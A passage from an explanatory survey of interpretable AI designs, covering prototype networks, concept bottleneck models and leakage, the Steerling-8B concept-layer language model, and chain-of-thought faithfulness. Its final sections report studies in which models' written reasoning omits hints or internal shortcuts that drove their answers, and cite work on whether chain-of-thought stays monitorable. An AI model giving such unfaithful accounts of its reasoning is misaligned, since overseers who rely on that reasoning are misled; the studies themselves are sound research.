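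Preparing the method took less than 20 minutes for each of 18 trained networks, and accuracy on new images held up as the researchers removed up to 100 random prototypes. Removing the prototypes and refitting the other weights also preserved accuracy, so the method's main advantages are its speed and its warning when a prototype is indispensable. In one case, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of a rather different one. The weight shown beside a prototype therefore depends partly on which of the equally good networks the developers happened to choose.

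This repair works only if users reject the right prototypes. A prototype that shows bare background is easy to spot, and Chen and colleagues had already proposed a way to prune such prototypes automatically. But no user could have found the JPEG artefacts by looking at the bird parts shown. A misplaced box might also lead a user to reject a prototype that does respond to the bird.

Other researchers have tried to improve the prototypes. In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) show a network in which three of the four best-matching prototypes cover overlapping areas near a bird's wing. Their method sorts the patches of each species into groups of about equal size and uses each group's average as a prototype, which spreads the prototypes over more parts of the bird. However, an average doesn't exactly match any one training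 patch, so the picture shown with each prototype is only the closest patch.

*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 papers on such networks and concludes that the number and quality of the prototypes are still the main problem. It describes one design that illustrates each prototype with several patches and another that separates colour from other features. A viewer can see what several patches have in common, but still has to decide which shared property the network uses.

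### The four questions applied to prototypes

The model computes each class score from the similarities and their weights, so the complete list of them accounts for the whole score. The list doesn't explain how the convolutional layers produced the cells. The few pairs shown account for only part of the score, and for most bird photographs they aren't enough to rule out a higher score for another class.

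Prototypes are shown as pictures without names, which avoids a wrong label but means viewers have to decide what each picture represents. Someone who sees a woodpecker's head will think "red crown", but nothing in the network confirms that the prototype represents the red crown.

The explanation can be used to predict exactly how changes to the last step affect the class score. If the head prototype has a weight of 1 for the woodpecker class, setting that weight to zero lowers the class score by 6.499. The effect of painting over the bird's head is much harder to predict, because the convolutional layers would compute new cells and the prototype's best match might then be somewhere else in the photograph.

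## Concept bottleneck models and what their concepts carry

In a concept bottleneck model, unlike in a prototype network, people name the concepts in advance. They label the training images with concepts such as "red breast", and the network learns to output a value for each concept before it predicts a class. Researchers had built such models by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea by showing how to convert an ordinary network into one. The conversion resizes one layer to have one unit per concept and penalises wrong concept values during training.

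### From image to concepts to class

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first turns an image into concept values, for example 0.9 for "red breast" and 0.1 for "striped head". The second predicts the class from these values alone.

Training has two errors to reduce. The concept error measures how far the values are from people's labels, and the label error measures how far the predicted class is from the true one. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of reducing them:

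- *Independent training.* The first part learns to predict the concepts from images. The second learns to predict the class from the true concepts, and receives the first part's values only once training is over.
- *Sequential training.* The first part learns in the same way, but the second then learns from the first part's values, mistakes included.
- *Joint training.* Both parts learn together by minimising label error + λ × concept error.

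In joint training, a small λ lets the concept values differ from people's labels wherever that helps predict the class. At λ = 0, the model is an ordinary classifier.

A person can correct a concept value and see the prediction change. If a radiologist notices that the "bone spur" a network reports is only a flaw in the X-ray, they can set that value to zero, and the second part of the network computes a new grade for the disease. The same correction would not change the prediction in the lung-nodule networks that Elton criticised, because their attribute scores come from a separate branch.

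### Knee X-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays and on the 11,788 bird photographs of CUB. Each X-ray has a grade from 0 to 3 for the severity of osteoarthritis, a joint disease, and radiologists recorded ten concepts for it. Each bird photograph has labels for 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. Because these attribute labels were unreliable, the researchers gave every photograph of a species the attributes recorded for most photographs of that species.

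| Training | Knee X-rays: typical error in grades | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, but reduced it by between 2 and 7 percentage points on the birds. About 97 per cent of the predicted bird attributes matched the labels. When the researchers pasted each species onto one kind of background for training and a different kind for testing, the joint bottleneck model got 48 per cent of the birds wrong, compared with 63 per cent for the ordinary network.

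The researchers simulated a radiologist's corrections by replacing the model's concept values with the recorded ones. Correcting two concepts lowered the typical error on the X-rays from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also improved the bird results, though for this test the researchers assumed that experts never misjudge an attribute and that all birds of a species look alike.

One X-ray model, a joint model with a λ of only 0.01, got slightly worse when it received the true concepts. This suggests that its value for "bone spur" carried other information too, because otherwise receiving the true value should have helped.

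### When wing colour gives away the species

An invented example shows how this can happen. Sparrows and wrens both have brown wings, so the true value of "brown wings" is 1 for both. Suppose the network outputs 0.91 for every sparrow and 0.94 for every wren. Both values are close to the truth, but a final layer with large weights can tell the species apart:

score(wren) − score(sparrow) = 100 × "brown wings" − 92.5

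The result is −1.5 for a sparrow and +1.5 for a wren, so the model is always right. Its explanation is that it decided by "brown wings". This describes the arithmetic correctly, but the concept's name is misleading, because both birds have brown wings and the small difference in value may come from the beak or the tail. Such extra information in a concept's value is called leakage. It resembles the codes in which a selector's choice of words reveals the answer.

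Leakage can also cause a correct intervention to produce a wrong prediction. If someone sees that the sparrow has brown wings and replaces 0.91 with the true value of 1, the difference in scores becomes +7.5 and the model predicts "wren".

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, but the only concepts were "4" and "5", and the data contained neither digit. The true concepts were therefore useless, yet the network's graded values predicted the answer better than yes-or-no values did. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports a similar test on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the label. Accuracy was high with graded values and fell to about 50 per cent, the level of guessing, when the researchers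 rounded them to yes or no.

The knee X-rays provide evidence from real images. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models with only one of the ten concepts. Predicting the grade from the concept's true value gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept, and independently trained models had similar errors, between 0.58 and 0.79. Jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as with all ten concepts (0.42), so their predicted value for the single concept evidently contained much more information than the concept itself.

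Margeloiu and colleagues also used heat maps to find which pixels affected each bird concept. In these maps, "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, even with independent training. They concede that heat maps may be unsuited to this purpose, so this evidence is weaker.

### Measuring the extra information

Leakage is easy to define in terms of mutual information, which Elton's relatedness score also uses. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare what the model's value reveals about the class with what the true concept reveals:

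leakage of concept i = (MI(ĉᵢ, y) − MI(cᵢ, y)) / H(y)

Here ĉᵢ is the model's value, cᵢ the true concept and y the class. H(y) is the uncertainty about the class when nothing else is known. Dividing by it keeps the score from exceeding 1, and negative results count as zero. In the example with sparrows and wrens, the score is 1 because the true concept gives no information about the class, while the model's value determines it completely. A second score makes the same comparison for pairs of concepts, to detect, for example, a value for "brown wings" that gives too much information about the beak.

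Leakage can be invisible in ordinary accuracy figures. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.01. Both predicted all the concepts and classes correctly. When the researchers replaced every concept value with the true one, the first model stayed as accurate as a final part trained on true concepts, but the second fell 67 percentage points below that level. Across eight datasets, the class-leakage score correlated with this kind of drop in accuracy at between 0.49 and 0.84.

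Removing concepts that the task needs increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a final layer too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9, because the concept values then have to carry the combinations that the layer can't compute. A single weighted sum is the easiest final layer to read, so choosing it for readability can make the concepts less accurate. Raising λ reduced leakage but never removed it.

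Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, consider all the concepts together:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | c, ĉ)

Leakage can also be measured by training two classifiers, one that predicts the class from the true concepts and another that predicts it from the true concepts plus the model's concept values. Leakage is how much less uncertain the second classifier is about the class. This avoids a weakness of the first formula, in which the class information lost when a concept is badly predicted can cancel out the information that leaked in.

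The evidence for this measure comes mainly from artificial data with 30 known levels of leakage. The estimates fell as the true level fell, but they varied with the type of classifier and were negative for some small datasets, even though leakage cannot be negative.

Both formulas use human labels as the true concepts, which causes a problem with the bird photographs. Every photograph of a species is labelled with the same list of attributes, and each species has a different list, so the true concepts identify the species. H(y | c) is therefore zero, and the second formula gives zero leakage for any model, however the model computes its concept values.

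### Rounding the values or penalising the extra information

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective, which rewards a value for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. In principle, a single value could encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective. The word "bottleneck" refers to the number of units in the layer, and that number puts little limit on the information they carry.

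Their remedy is to penalize any variation in a concept's value that the concept itself doesn't determine. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the value towards 3 if the concept is present and towards −3 if it is absent. Sparrows and wrens would then get nearly the same value for "brown wings".

To test it, they left some image properties out of the list of concepts and measured how much more the model's concept values revealed about those properties than the true concepts did. MPI3D consists of pictures of simple objects, and the task is to name the object's shape. The yes-or-no design in the table also models how the concepts depend on each other.

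| Design | Leakage: MPI3D | Leakage: birds | Accuracy: MPI3D | Accuracy: birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 3.8% | 100.0% | 77.4% |
| Standard bottleneck | 28.1% | 3.8% | 99.9% | 77.6% |
| Yes-or-no values | 28.2% before rounding | 3.9% before rounding | 24.2% | 75.5% |
| Weak penalty | 10.7% | 3.4% | 92.7% | 78.3% |
| Medium penalty | 6.7% | 2.8% | 46.0% | 77.4% |
| Strong penalty | 0.0% | 2.4% | 24.9% | 73.5% |

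On MPI3D, the concepts alone support an accuracy of only about 25 per cent, so leakage accounts for the other 75 points of the standard model's accuracy. The weak penalty removed more than half of the leakage but lowered accuracy by only 7 points, so a little leakage can raise accuracy a lot. On the bird data, the strong penalty lowered accuracy by 4 points, and the drop in leakage was within the margin of error.

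Rounding concept values to yes or no removes differences such as that between 0.91 and 0.94, and Parisini and colleagues consider independently trained models with rounded values free of leakage by definition. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) offers some support. When concept labels are shuffled, a model that relies on the concepts' meaning should do no better than chance. The yes-or-no model stayed at or near chance, while a "label-free" model, a type that usually gets its concepts from a language model instead of human annotators, remained almost as accurate as before.

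But yes-or-no values can form a code. Eight of them have 256 combinations, enough to give each of the 200 bird species its own. Mahinpei and colleagues had already warned that even random yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount of information about simple images.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, trained classifiers on the original records, in which one online worker had noted the attributes visible in each photograph. The best classifier identified the right species in 37.5 per cent of the photographs, while published concept models exceed 70 per cent. The records contain errors, so 37.5 per cent isn't a strict limit, but the gap is large.

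They then trained a ResNet-50 on the concepts alone, using the species-wide labels. A simple classifier could identify the species from the network's concept values 72.1 per cent of the time, and 72.6 per cent after rounding. Rounding didn't lower the accuracy because training on species-wide labels encourages the network to recognise the species. If a bird is labelled as having yellow legs but the photograph doesn't show them, the network can only get the concept right by working out the species first. It then infers the leg colour from the species, when the leg colour is supposed to explain the species.

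Restricting each concept to patches of 33 by 33 pixels, as in BagNet, had a much larger effect, lowering the figure to 42.8 per cent. The network still often predicted wing, body and tail concepts from the bird's head. The head is the best guide to the species, and the network can predict every concept on a species-wide list from the species. Training on the per-photograph records reduced this bias but didn't remove it.

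### The defence of leakage

Most of this research treats leakage as a fault to remove. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model that has to recognise reptiles without the concept "scales" must either get that information some other way or make mistakes, and users are unlikely to accept a large loss of accuracy for a cleaner explanation.

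Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra information supplies what the named concepts lack and is separate from the part of the model that changes when someone corrects a concept. To encourage this, training also penalizes the label error when every concept has its true value. This teaches the second part of the model to respond properly to corrections.

The main example is a bird model that uses only 22 of the 112 concepts, alongside a channel of 500 unnamed numbers. It named the right species for 73.3 per cent of the photographs, compared with 47.6 per cent for an independently trained model without the channel. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, and correcting the first model's concept predictions still improved its accuracy. Without the additional penalty, correcting concept predictions had hardly helped models with such a large channel.

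This refutes the general claim that leakage makes corrections useless. The defence therefore covers models that an expert uses to get accurate predictions by correcting concepts or supplying hints. Espinosa Zarlenga does not try to rebut the concern that leaked information may include unsafe shortcuts, but accepts it as legitimate and regards it as a problem of neural networks in general.

The defence is less successful on explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga says that critics rarely define interpretability, and tests one possible meaning by comparing the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, the models shared 4.3 of the five, almost as many as the 4.5 shared by two models that differed only in their random starting point. But 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones, so this overlap doesn't show how much of a prediction the named concepts account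 for.

Espinosa Zarlenga also concedes that users can't fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning, but replies that no concept model can fully explain its predictions if its list of concepts is incomplete. This confuses explaining why a bird is a wren with explaining why the model predicted "wren". Twenty-two concepts can't do the first, but they can do the second if the prediction depends only on them, even when it is wrong. In a leaky model, some of the reasons for the prediction don't correspond to any named concept. A partial explanation may be enough for a birdwatcher, but a refused loan applicant also needs to know about the missing part.

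An unnamed channel is still better for the reader than leakage inside the named concepts. If the final step is a weighted sum, the model can show the channel's total contribution separately, but with leakage, nobody can see how much of "brown wings" is about the beak. The channel also makes corrections less certain to work. Koh and colleagues pointed out that it may carry information about the wings too, which remains after someone corrects the named value.

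Saralajew and colleagues agree that leakage can be harmless, but want researchers to establish where the extra accuracy comes from before they credit it to the concepts.

### The four questions applied to named concepts

The concept values are part of the computation. In the standard design, they and the final part of the model account for the whole prediction, but they don't explain how the first part computed them from the image. If the model also has an unnamed channel, the named concepts account for only part of the prediction. The same is true of concept embedding models, which show one value per concept but pass a longer list of numbers to the final layer. When Saralajew and colleagues trained one on the per-photograph records, it was right 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 52.2 per cent for a classifier that received only the displayed values.

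The weak point of concept bottleneck models is their concept names. People choose the names, and training ties the model's values to labels for those concepts, which is more than SENN or prototype networks offer. But a value's agreement with its label doesn't show that it describes the named part of the bird in the photograph.

Anyone who knows the model's final part can calculate exactly how correcting a concept's value will change the prediction. Whether the correction improves the prediction depends on leakage, as the example of the sparrow with brown wings shows. The effects of changing the photograph are harder to follow. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that a concept refers to, the concept embedding model's value for that concept fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the predicted species changed in 19.4 per cent of cases.

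## A language model built around named concepts

Koh and colleagues' bird model used 112 concepts to choose among 200 species. A language model chooses among about 100,000 words and word fragments, on any subject, and nobody had a list of concepts long enough for that. The company Guide Labs used other language models to compile a list of 33,732 concepts, then trained Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters (adjustable numbers), to route its output through them.

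Guide Labs' release post *Steerling-8B* (February 2026) presents the model of that name as the first inherently interpretable language model. There were earlier ones, but they were much smaller and had far fewer concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's design and the company's own tests.

### Writing by filling in hidden words

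A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one. Most language models write from left to right, one token at a time. Steerling-8B is instead a masked diffusion language model. During training, a program replaces random tokens in a text with a mask token, and the network learns to predict the originals. The program may hide only a few tokens or nearly all of them.

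The model generates text by placing a block of 64 masks after the prompt and computing a score for every token in its vocabulary at each masked position. It fills the position with the highest confidence, then runs again with that token in place. When the block is full, it starts the next one.

Steerling-8B's main network has 32 layers and produces a hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers, for each position. The model has a concept layer between the hidden state and the token scores, whereas an ordinary language model computes the scores directly from the hidden state.

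### How a token's score splits

Each named concept has a direction, which is also a list of 4,096 numbers. At every position, the concept layer computes an activation between 0 and 1 for each concept and multiplies the concept's direction by it. Adding up the results gives the named part of the hidden state, k. The layer does the same with 101,196 unnamed concepts, which the model develops during training, to get the unnamed part, u. Whatever remains is the residual, ε:

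h = k + u + ε

The output layer stores a list of weights W for each token y. It multiplies the hidden state by these weights, number by number, and adds up the products. Because this step is linear, the score splits in the same way:

score(y) = k·W(y) + u·W(y) + ε·W(y)

The first two terms split further into one contribution per concept. The final version of the model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at a position, so there are at most 161 contributions, including the residual.

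Here is an invented example for the sentence "The minister lost the [hidden word]", with two candidate tokens:

| Part of the sum | Activation | Contribution to "election" | Contribution to "match" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "State elections" (named) | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| "Football" (named) | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| All unnamed concepts | | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Residual | | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Score | | 5.0 | 2.0 |

The model scores "election" 3 points higher than "match", which makes "election" about 20 times as probable. As with class activation maps, only the difference between scores affects the probabilities. The residual adds 0.5 to the score for "election" and 0.7 to the score for "match", so it reduces the lead of "election" by 0.2 points.

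The split is exact only because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. The parts would add up correctly even if the concept directions were random. Madsen and colleagues note that with the residual included, the concept layer passes on exactly the hidden state it received. A SENN has a similar problem, since its weighted sum can be correct without being informative.

The split is informative because training rewards the model for activating the concepts labelled in a text and randomly deletes parts of the residual so that the model can't depend on them. Guide Labs also removed the entire residual from the trained model and found only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is better evidence than the exact sum, because without the residual the output layer receives only the concepts.

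The residual still helps during training. A smaller model trained without one levelled off at about 31 per cent accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a text, compared with 36 per cent for the same model with a residual.

### What if this word were absent?

Someone may also want to know which words in the prompt mattered. The obvious test is to remove a word and see how the score changes:

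effect of word i = score(y) − score(y with word i masked)

This test is unreliable with most left-to-right models. Researchers have to replace the word with something like a row of zeros, which never appeared in the network's training, so the change in output may reflect the unfamiliar input more than the missing word. Steerling-8B was trained with masks in every part of a text, and a mask always meant that the word there was unknown. When the developers later trained the model to follow instructions, they still masked words in the user's questions as well as in the answers.

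A mask still shows that a word belongs there. If the rest of the sentence makes the word easy to guess, masking it will change little, even if the model relied on it.

Madsen and colleagues use integrated gradients, a method that moves a token's internal representation from the mask to the real word in small steps and averages how strongly the score responds along the way. In training, a token is either masked or visible, so the model has seen only the two ends of this path, although they say it was trained on the states along it. Masking the word avoids the unfamiliar states in between.

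### Finding similar training texts

Steerling-8B comes with a third kind of explanation, a set of training passages that resemble its output. The developers divided the training texts into about 11 billion passages and used a separate model to turn each one into a list of 1,024 numbers. For a passage Steerling-8B wrote, the system averages the hidden states, and a small additional network converts the average into a list of the same kind. A search program then returns the training passages whose lists are closest to that one.

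In a test on 1,000 passages taken from the index, the search found the original among its top ten results 96.8 per cent of the time. This shows that the search works, but it doesn't test the conversion from Steerling-8B's hidden states.

Madsen and colleagues state that the results show similarity, not influence. A passage on the list may have had no effect on the output, and the passage that taught the model a fact may be missing. Their formal definition also requires the similarity to come from the model's own representations, but the index holds representations from another model. By the definitions used here, the list is a post hoc explanation.

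### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable, for a particular kind of explanation, if its training ensures five things:

1. *Nativeness.* The quantities in the explanation take part in computing the output.
2. *Agreement.* The explanation predicts how the score will respond to a change before anyone makes the change. The error may not exceed a chosen tolerance.
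3. *Validity.* Training has prepared the model for changes of this kind.
4. *Interpretation.* The description of each quantity is accurate.
5. *Coverage.* The quantities account for at least a chosen fraction of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

The first three concern cause and effect inside the model, and the last two concern meaning. A model with leakage can meet the first three but fail on interpretation.

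The conditions apply only to specified questions, such as how much each concept contributed to a token's score. Madsen and colleagues "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable". The definition also doesn't fix the tolerance or the fraction, so a model that satisfies it at one setting may fail at a stricter one.

Nativeness depends on how the program handles the residual. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test, which requires that changing the interpretable parts directly changes the output. In the invented example, setting "State elections" to zero lowers the score for "election" from 5.0 to 1.4, so "match" scores highest. But the score falls only if the residual keeps its old value. If the program recalculated the residual after the change, it would add back exactly what the change had removed.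 Gao and colleagues count models with side channels like this residual as interpretable by design, but only partly faithful.

Agreement is exact for a change made in the final sum, like this one. But to steer the model's writing, the developers add a concept's direction to the hidden states in earlier layers, and later layers can transform it in ways the sum doesn't predict. At first, steering toward some of the less common concepts didn't work at any strength the developers tried, so they added short training phases to teach the model to respond.

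They tested steering on 72 concepts, with a language model as judge. On a scale from 0 to 2, the steered text scored 1.25 for expressing the concept and 1.06 for quality. Naming the concept in the prompt instead, which they tried on an earlier version of the model, scored 0.91 and 1.59. Steering therefore gets more of the concept into the text than prompting does, but the text is worse.

### How much of the prediction has a name

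To measure coverage, the developers take the sizes of the three terms in a token's score, ignoring minus signs, and calculate the share that belongs to the concepts:

share = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

In the invented example, the named concepts contribute 3.5 to "election", the unnamed ones 1.0 and the residual 0.5, so the named and unnamed concepts together account for 90 per cent of the total. For Steerling-8B, this share averaged 87.6 per cent, and it rose to 89.3 per cent after training on instructions.

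These figures combine named and unnamed concepts, so they don't show how much of a prediction comes from concepts a person could read. In the example, the named concepts account for only 70 per cent. The gap between the combined and named figures could be large in the real model, because the unnamed concepts are trained to reproduce whatever the named ones leave out. A model could score close to 100 per cent even if its predictions came almost entirely from unnamed concepts.

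### Whether the names are right

The developers built the list of concepts, called Atlas, from 6.6 million documents, which they cut into 44 million short passages. A language model tagged each passage with its topics, style and purpose, producing about 14 million different tags. A program grouped similar tags and discarded incoherent groups. A language model then named the remaining groups, and the developers merged near-duplicates.

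A concept name written by a language model may sound sensible without describing anything people would recognise. Madsen and colleagues tested this in two stages. In the first, nine people tried to name 100 concepts after seeing only the words that were unusually common in passages with each concept. They found a recognisable idea in 55 per cent of cases, judged 27 per cent borderline and called 17 per cent incoherent.

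In the second stage, eight people rated how well different names fitted the same words, without knowing where the names came from:

| Source of the name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another person | 3.50 |
| Concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| Neighbouring concept in a subject catalogue | 2.08 |

The Atlas names did better than the human ones, so they are evidently more than fluent guesses. But this stage covered only 34 concepts, about one in a thousand. It also tested the names against words from documents, before Steerling-8B was involved, so a name that fits a group of texts may not accurately describe what the model computes.

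The training labels are rougher than the concept names. Another model assigned concepts to all 11 billion passages, and a language model that checked a sample rated these assignments 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 3 means the concept is moderately present. Each label also covers a whole passage, typically about 150 tokens, and doesn't show which tokens express the concept.

The developers listed the tokens whose scores each concept raises most in the trained model, then had a language model rate how well those tokens matched the concept's name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, between a partial match and a good one. Guide Labs also reports that the model scored 96.2 per cent at detecting named concepts in new text, on a measure where guessing would get 50.

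Neither test rules out leakage. The first measures only a concept's direction, so it can't detect extra information in the activation. The second measures only agreement with the labels, and leakage can occur without changing that agreement.

The developers tried to prevent leakage. Early in training, the output layer received the labelled concepts instead of the model's own activations, much as in Koh and colleagues' independent training, so extra information in the activations could not improve the model's predictions. The developers reduced this substitution to half of the cases during the main training and stopped it by the end of the next stage, because no labels are available when people use the model. This may have allowed some leakage to return.

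### What the concept layer costs

The developers trained many smaller models with and without the concept layer to find out whether it makes a model worse. Some were diffusion models and others generated text from left to right. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the layer makes a model slightly worse, by an amount that stays the same as models get larger, and that larger models are easier to interpret.

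Madsen and colleagues describe their experiments as covering three orders of magnitude of computing power, but the direct comparison between models with and without the concept layer covers much less. The largest budget was about 17 times the smallest for models without the layer, and about 31 times for models with it. Only Steerling-8B extends the range to a thousandfold or more, and it has no counterpart without the layer. The smallest models were also at a disadvantage because the concept layer made up 89 per cent of their parameters, compared with 4 per cent in Steerling-8B. As Madsen and colleagues acknowledge, this makes the models with the layer appear to improve faster than they otherwise would.

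The small models predicted Steerling-8B's results fairly well. Its prediction error was 2.72, against a forecast of 2.61, and 87.6 per cent of its scores came from concepts, against a forecast of 91.5 per cent.

The match between concepts and their names also improved with scale in the small models, but more training evidently doesn't always make a model easier to interpret. During Steerling-8B's training, the match peaked near 4 out of 5 in the first third and then fell. The overlap between named and unnamed concepts rose sharply in the last third, fell in the next stage and rose again during training on instructions.

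Madsen and colleagues also compared Steerling-8B with six older open models of similar size. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a short summary with the same title as the technical report, lists how much computing power each one used. The last column below leaves out GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Model | Training compute | Average of seven benchmarks | Average without GSM8K |
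|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 | 61.9 |

The six averages have a mean of 57.8, so Steerling-8B is about 10 per cent below its peers, as the developers say. Its lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek depends entirely on the mathematics problems. Steerling-8B solved 14 per cent of these before the developers added more mathematics to its training data, and 44 per cent afterwards. The version trained to follow instructions is further behind, averaging 33.6 on six benchmarks, compared with a mean of 45.4 for five similar models.

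These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the concept layer, because the models also differ in their training data and methods. LLaDA, another diffusion model, scored ten points higher than Steerling-8B but used about twice the computing power, so its lead could come from either the extra computing or the lack of a concept layer.

### The layers before the concepts

The concept layer explains only the last step. If "State elections" has an activation of 0.9, masking words in the prompt can show which ones raised it, but not how the 32 layers of the main network combined them. Any planning or calculation in those layers appears in the explanation only as a set of active concepts. For 17 × 23, the active concepts might include "multiplication" without showing how the model arrived at 391.

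Weight-sparse transformers, which Leo Gao and five colleagues presented in 2025, are an attempt to make those earlier layers readable. Most language models, including Steerling-8B, are transformers. In an ordinary transformer, each unit connects to many others and takes part in many unrelated computations. According to the 2026 survey by Gao and colleagues (a different Gao), training a transformer under a strict limit on its connections produces small groups of connected units, called circuits, that carry out a particular task and that researchers can trace step by step.

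The circuits are unlabeled, so someone still has to work out what each unit responds to, and according to the survey, a sparse network's units may still mix several meanings. Sparse networks also run inefficiently on current hardware, lose some capability and are hard to scale up. The researchers have therefore also trained sparse and ordinary networks together, with links between them, so that people can use findings from the sparse network to interpret the ordinary one.

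## Language models that explain their answers in words

Nearly all language models can write reasons for their answers, though most have neither a concept layer like Steerling-8B's nor circuits that a person can trace. The bank could describe its applicant to one of these models and get the reply "Refuse, because the debts are too high for the income". This reason fits the broad definition of a built-in explanation because the same network wrote both the reason and the verdict. The attribute scores in Elton's lung networks also fit that definition, though nobody had shown that the diagnosis depended on them.

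A language model's answer can depend on a written reason only if the model writes the reason first. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes free-text explanations from chain-of-thought reasoning, which a model writes step by step before it answers.

### Reasons before the answer and reasons after it

A typical language model reads everything written so far before it produces the next token. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe this in two steps. For an input x, the model M first generates the reasoning c and then the answer y:

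c ~ M(· | x), then y ~ M(· | x, c)

The symbol ~ means that the model draws the text at random from the probabilities it has computed. The answer here depends on the input and on the reasoning. If the model answers first and then writes an explanation e, the steps are:

y ~ M(· | x), then e ~ M(· | x, y)

When the model gives its answer first, the answer cannot depend on the explanation, because the explanation doesn't exist yet. The bank could delete everything after "Refuse" without changing the decision.

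Models do use reasoning that comes before the answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a test on 10 problems that its models solved correctly without any written reasoning. When the researchers supplied reasoning that led to a wrong answer, the models gave that answer on all 10.

Writing can also make a calculation possible. The network's fixed number of layers limits how much it can work out before producing a token, but it can write down an intermediate result and read it back. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, compared models' accuracy with and without written reasoning. On tasks that required multiplying long numbers, written reasoning raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 percentage points but Claude Opus 4.8's by at most 12. The same written steps may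 therefore carry out most of the calculation in one model and very little of it in another.

### Why the text is not a full record

Even reasoning that affects a language model's answer can leave out something important. The model still has access to the whole question when it writes the answer, so it can use facts that are missing from the reasoning. The final part of a concept bottleneck model, by contrast, receives only the concept values.

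In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call written reasoning faithful if it identifies all the factors that mattered and correctly describes how they led to the answer. They don't expect it to list every internal calculation.

Researchers who traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59 found that it combined ordinary calculation with a kind of lookup table, which included an entry for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying. That method also gives 95, so nobody could have noticed from the text alone that the explanation left out the lookup table.

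A careful reader can spot other gaps. In another example, the reasoning gives the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct length of 13 a few lines later with no mention of the change. The model must have worked out the correct length in a calculation it didn't write down.

Many researchers rely on a model's chain of thought anyway. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers that use chain-of-thought reasoning, and in 21.7 per cent of them the methods or safety claims depended on treating the chain of thought as a true account of the model's reasoning. Among papers on medical AI, this was the case for 14 out of 35.

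### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can plant a hint in a question to look for omissions in a model's stated reasoning without examining the network. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with an added sentence such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D". When a model switched to D, a second language model judged whether the reasoning said that the professor's opinion had changed the answer, rather than just repeating the hint.

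Three reasoning models, trained to reason at length before answering, passed this test in 47, 59 and 68 per cent of cases. The highest rate for an ordinary model was 13 per cent. The rates also depended on the hint. When a black square marked the suggested answer, the reasoning models acknowledged its influence in only 17 to 35 per cent of cases. When the user objected and asked "Are you sure?", the rate was close to zero for every model.

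Zaman and Srivastava repeated the experiment with three smaller models and found that the reasoning omitted the hint in at least 80 per cent of cases. They object to calling all of these cases unfaithful, because any short text has to leave things out. When they generated many responses to each question, one model had a nearly 90 per cent chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts. Extra attempts made little difference for the black squares, or for hints placed in the data surrounding the question.

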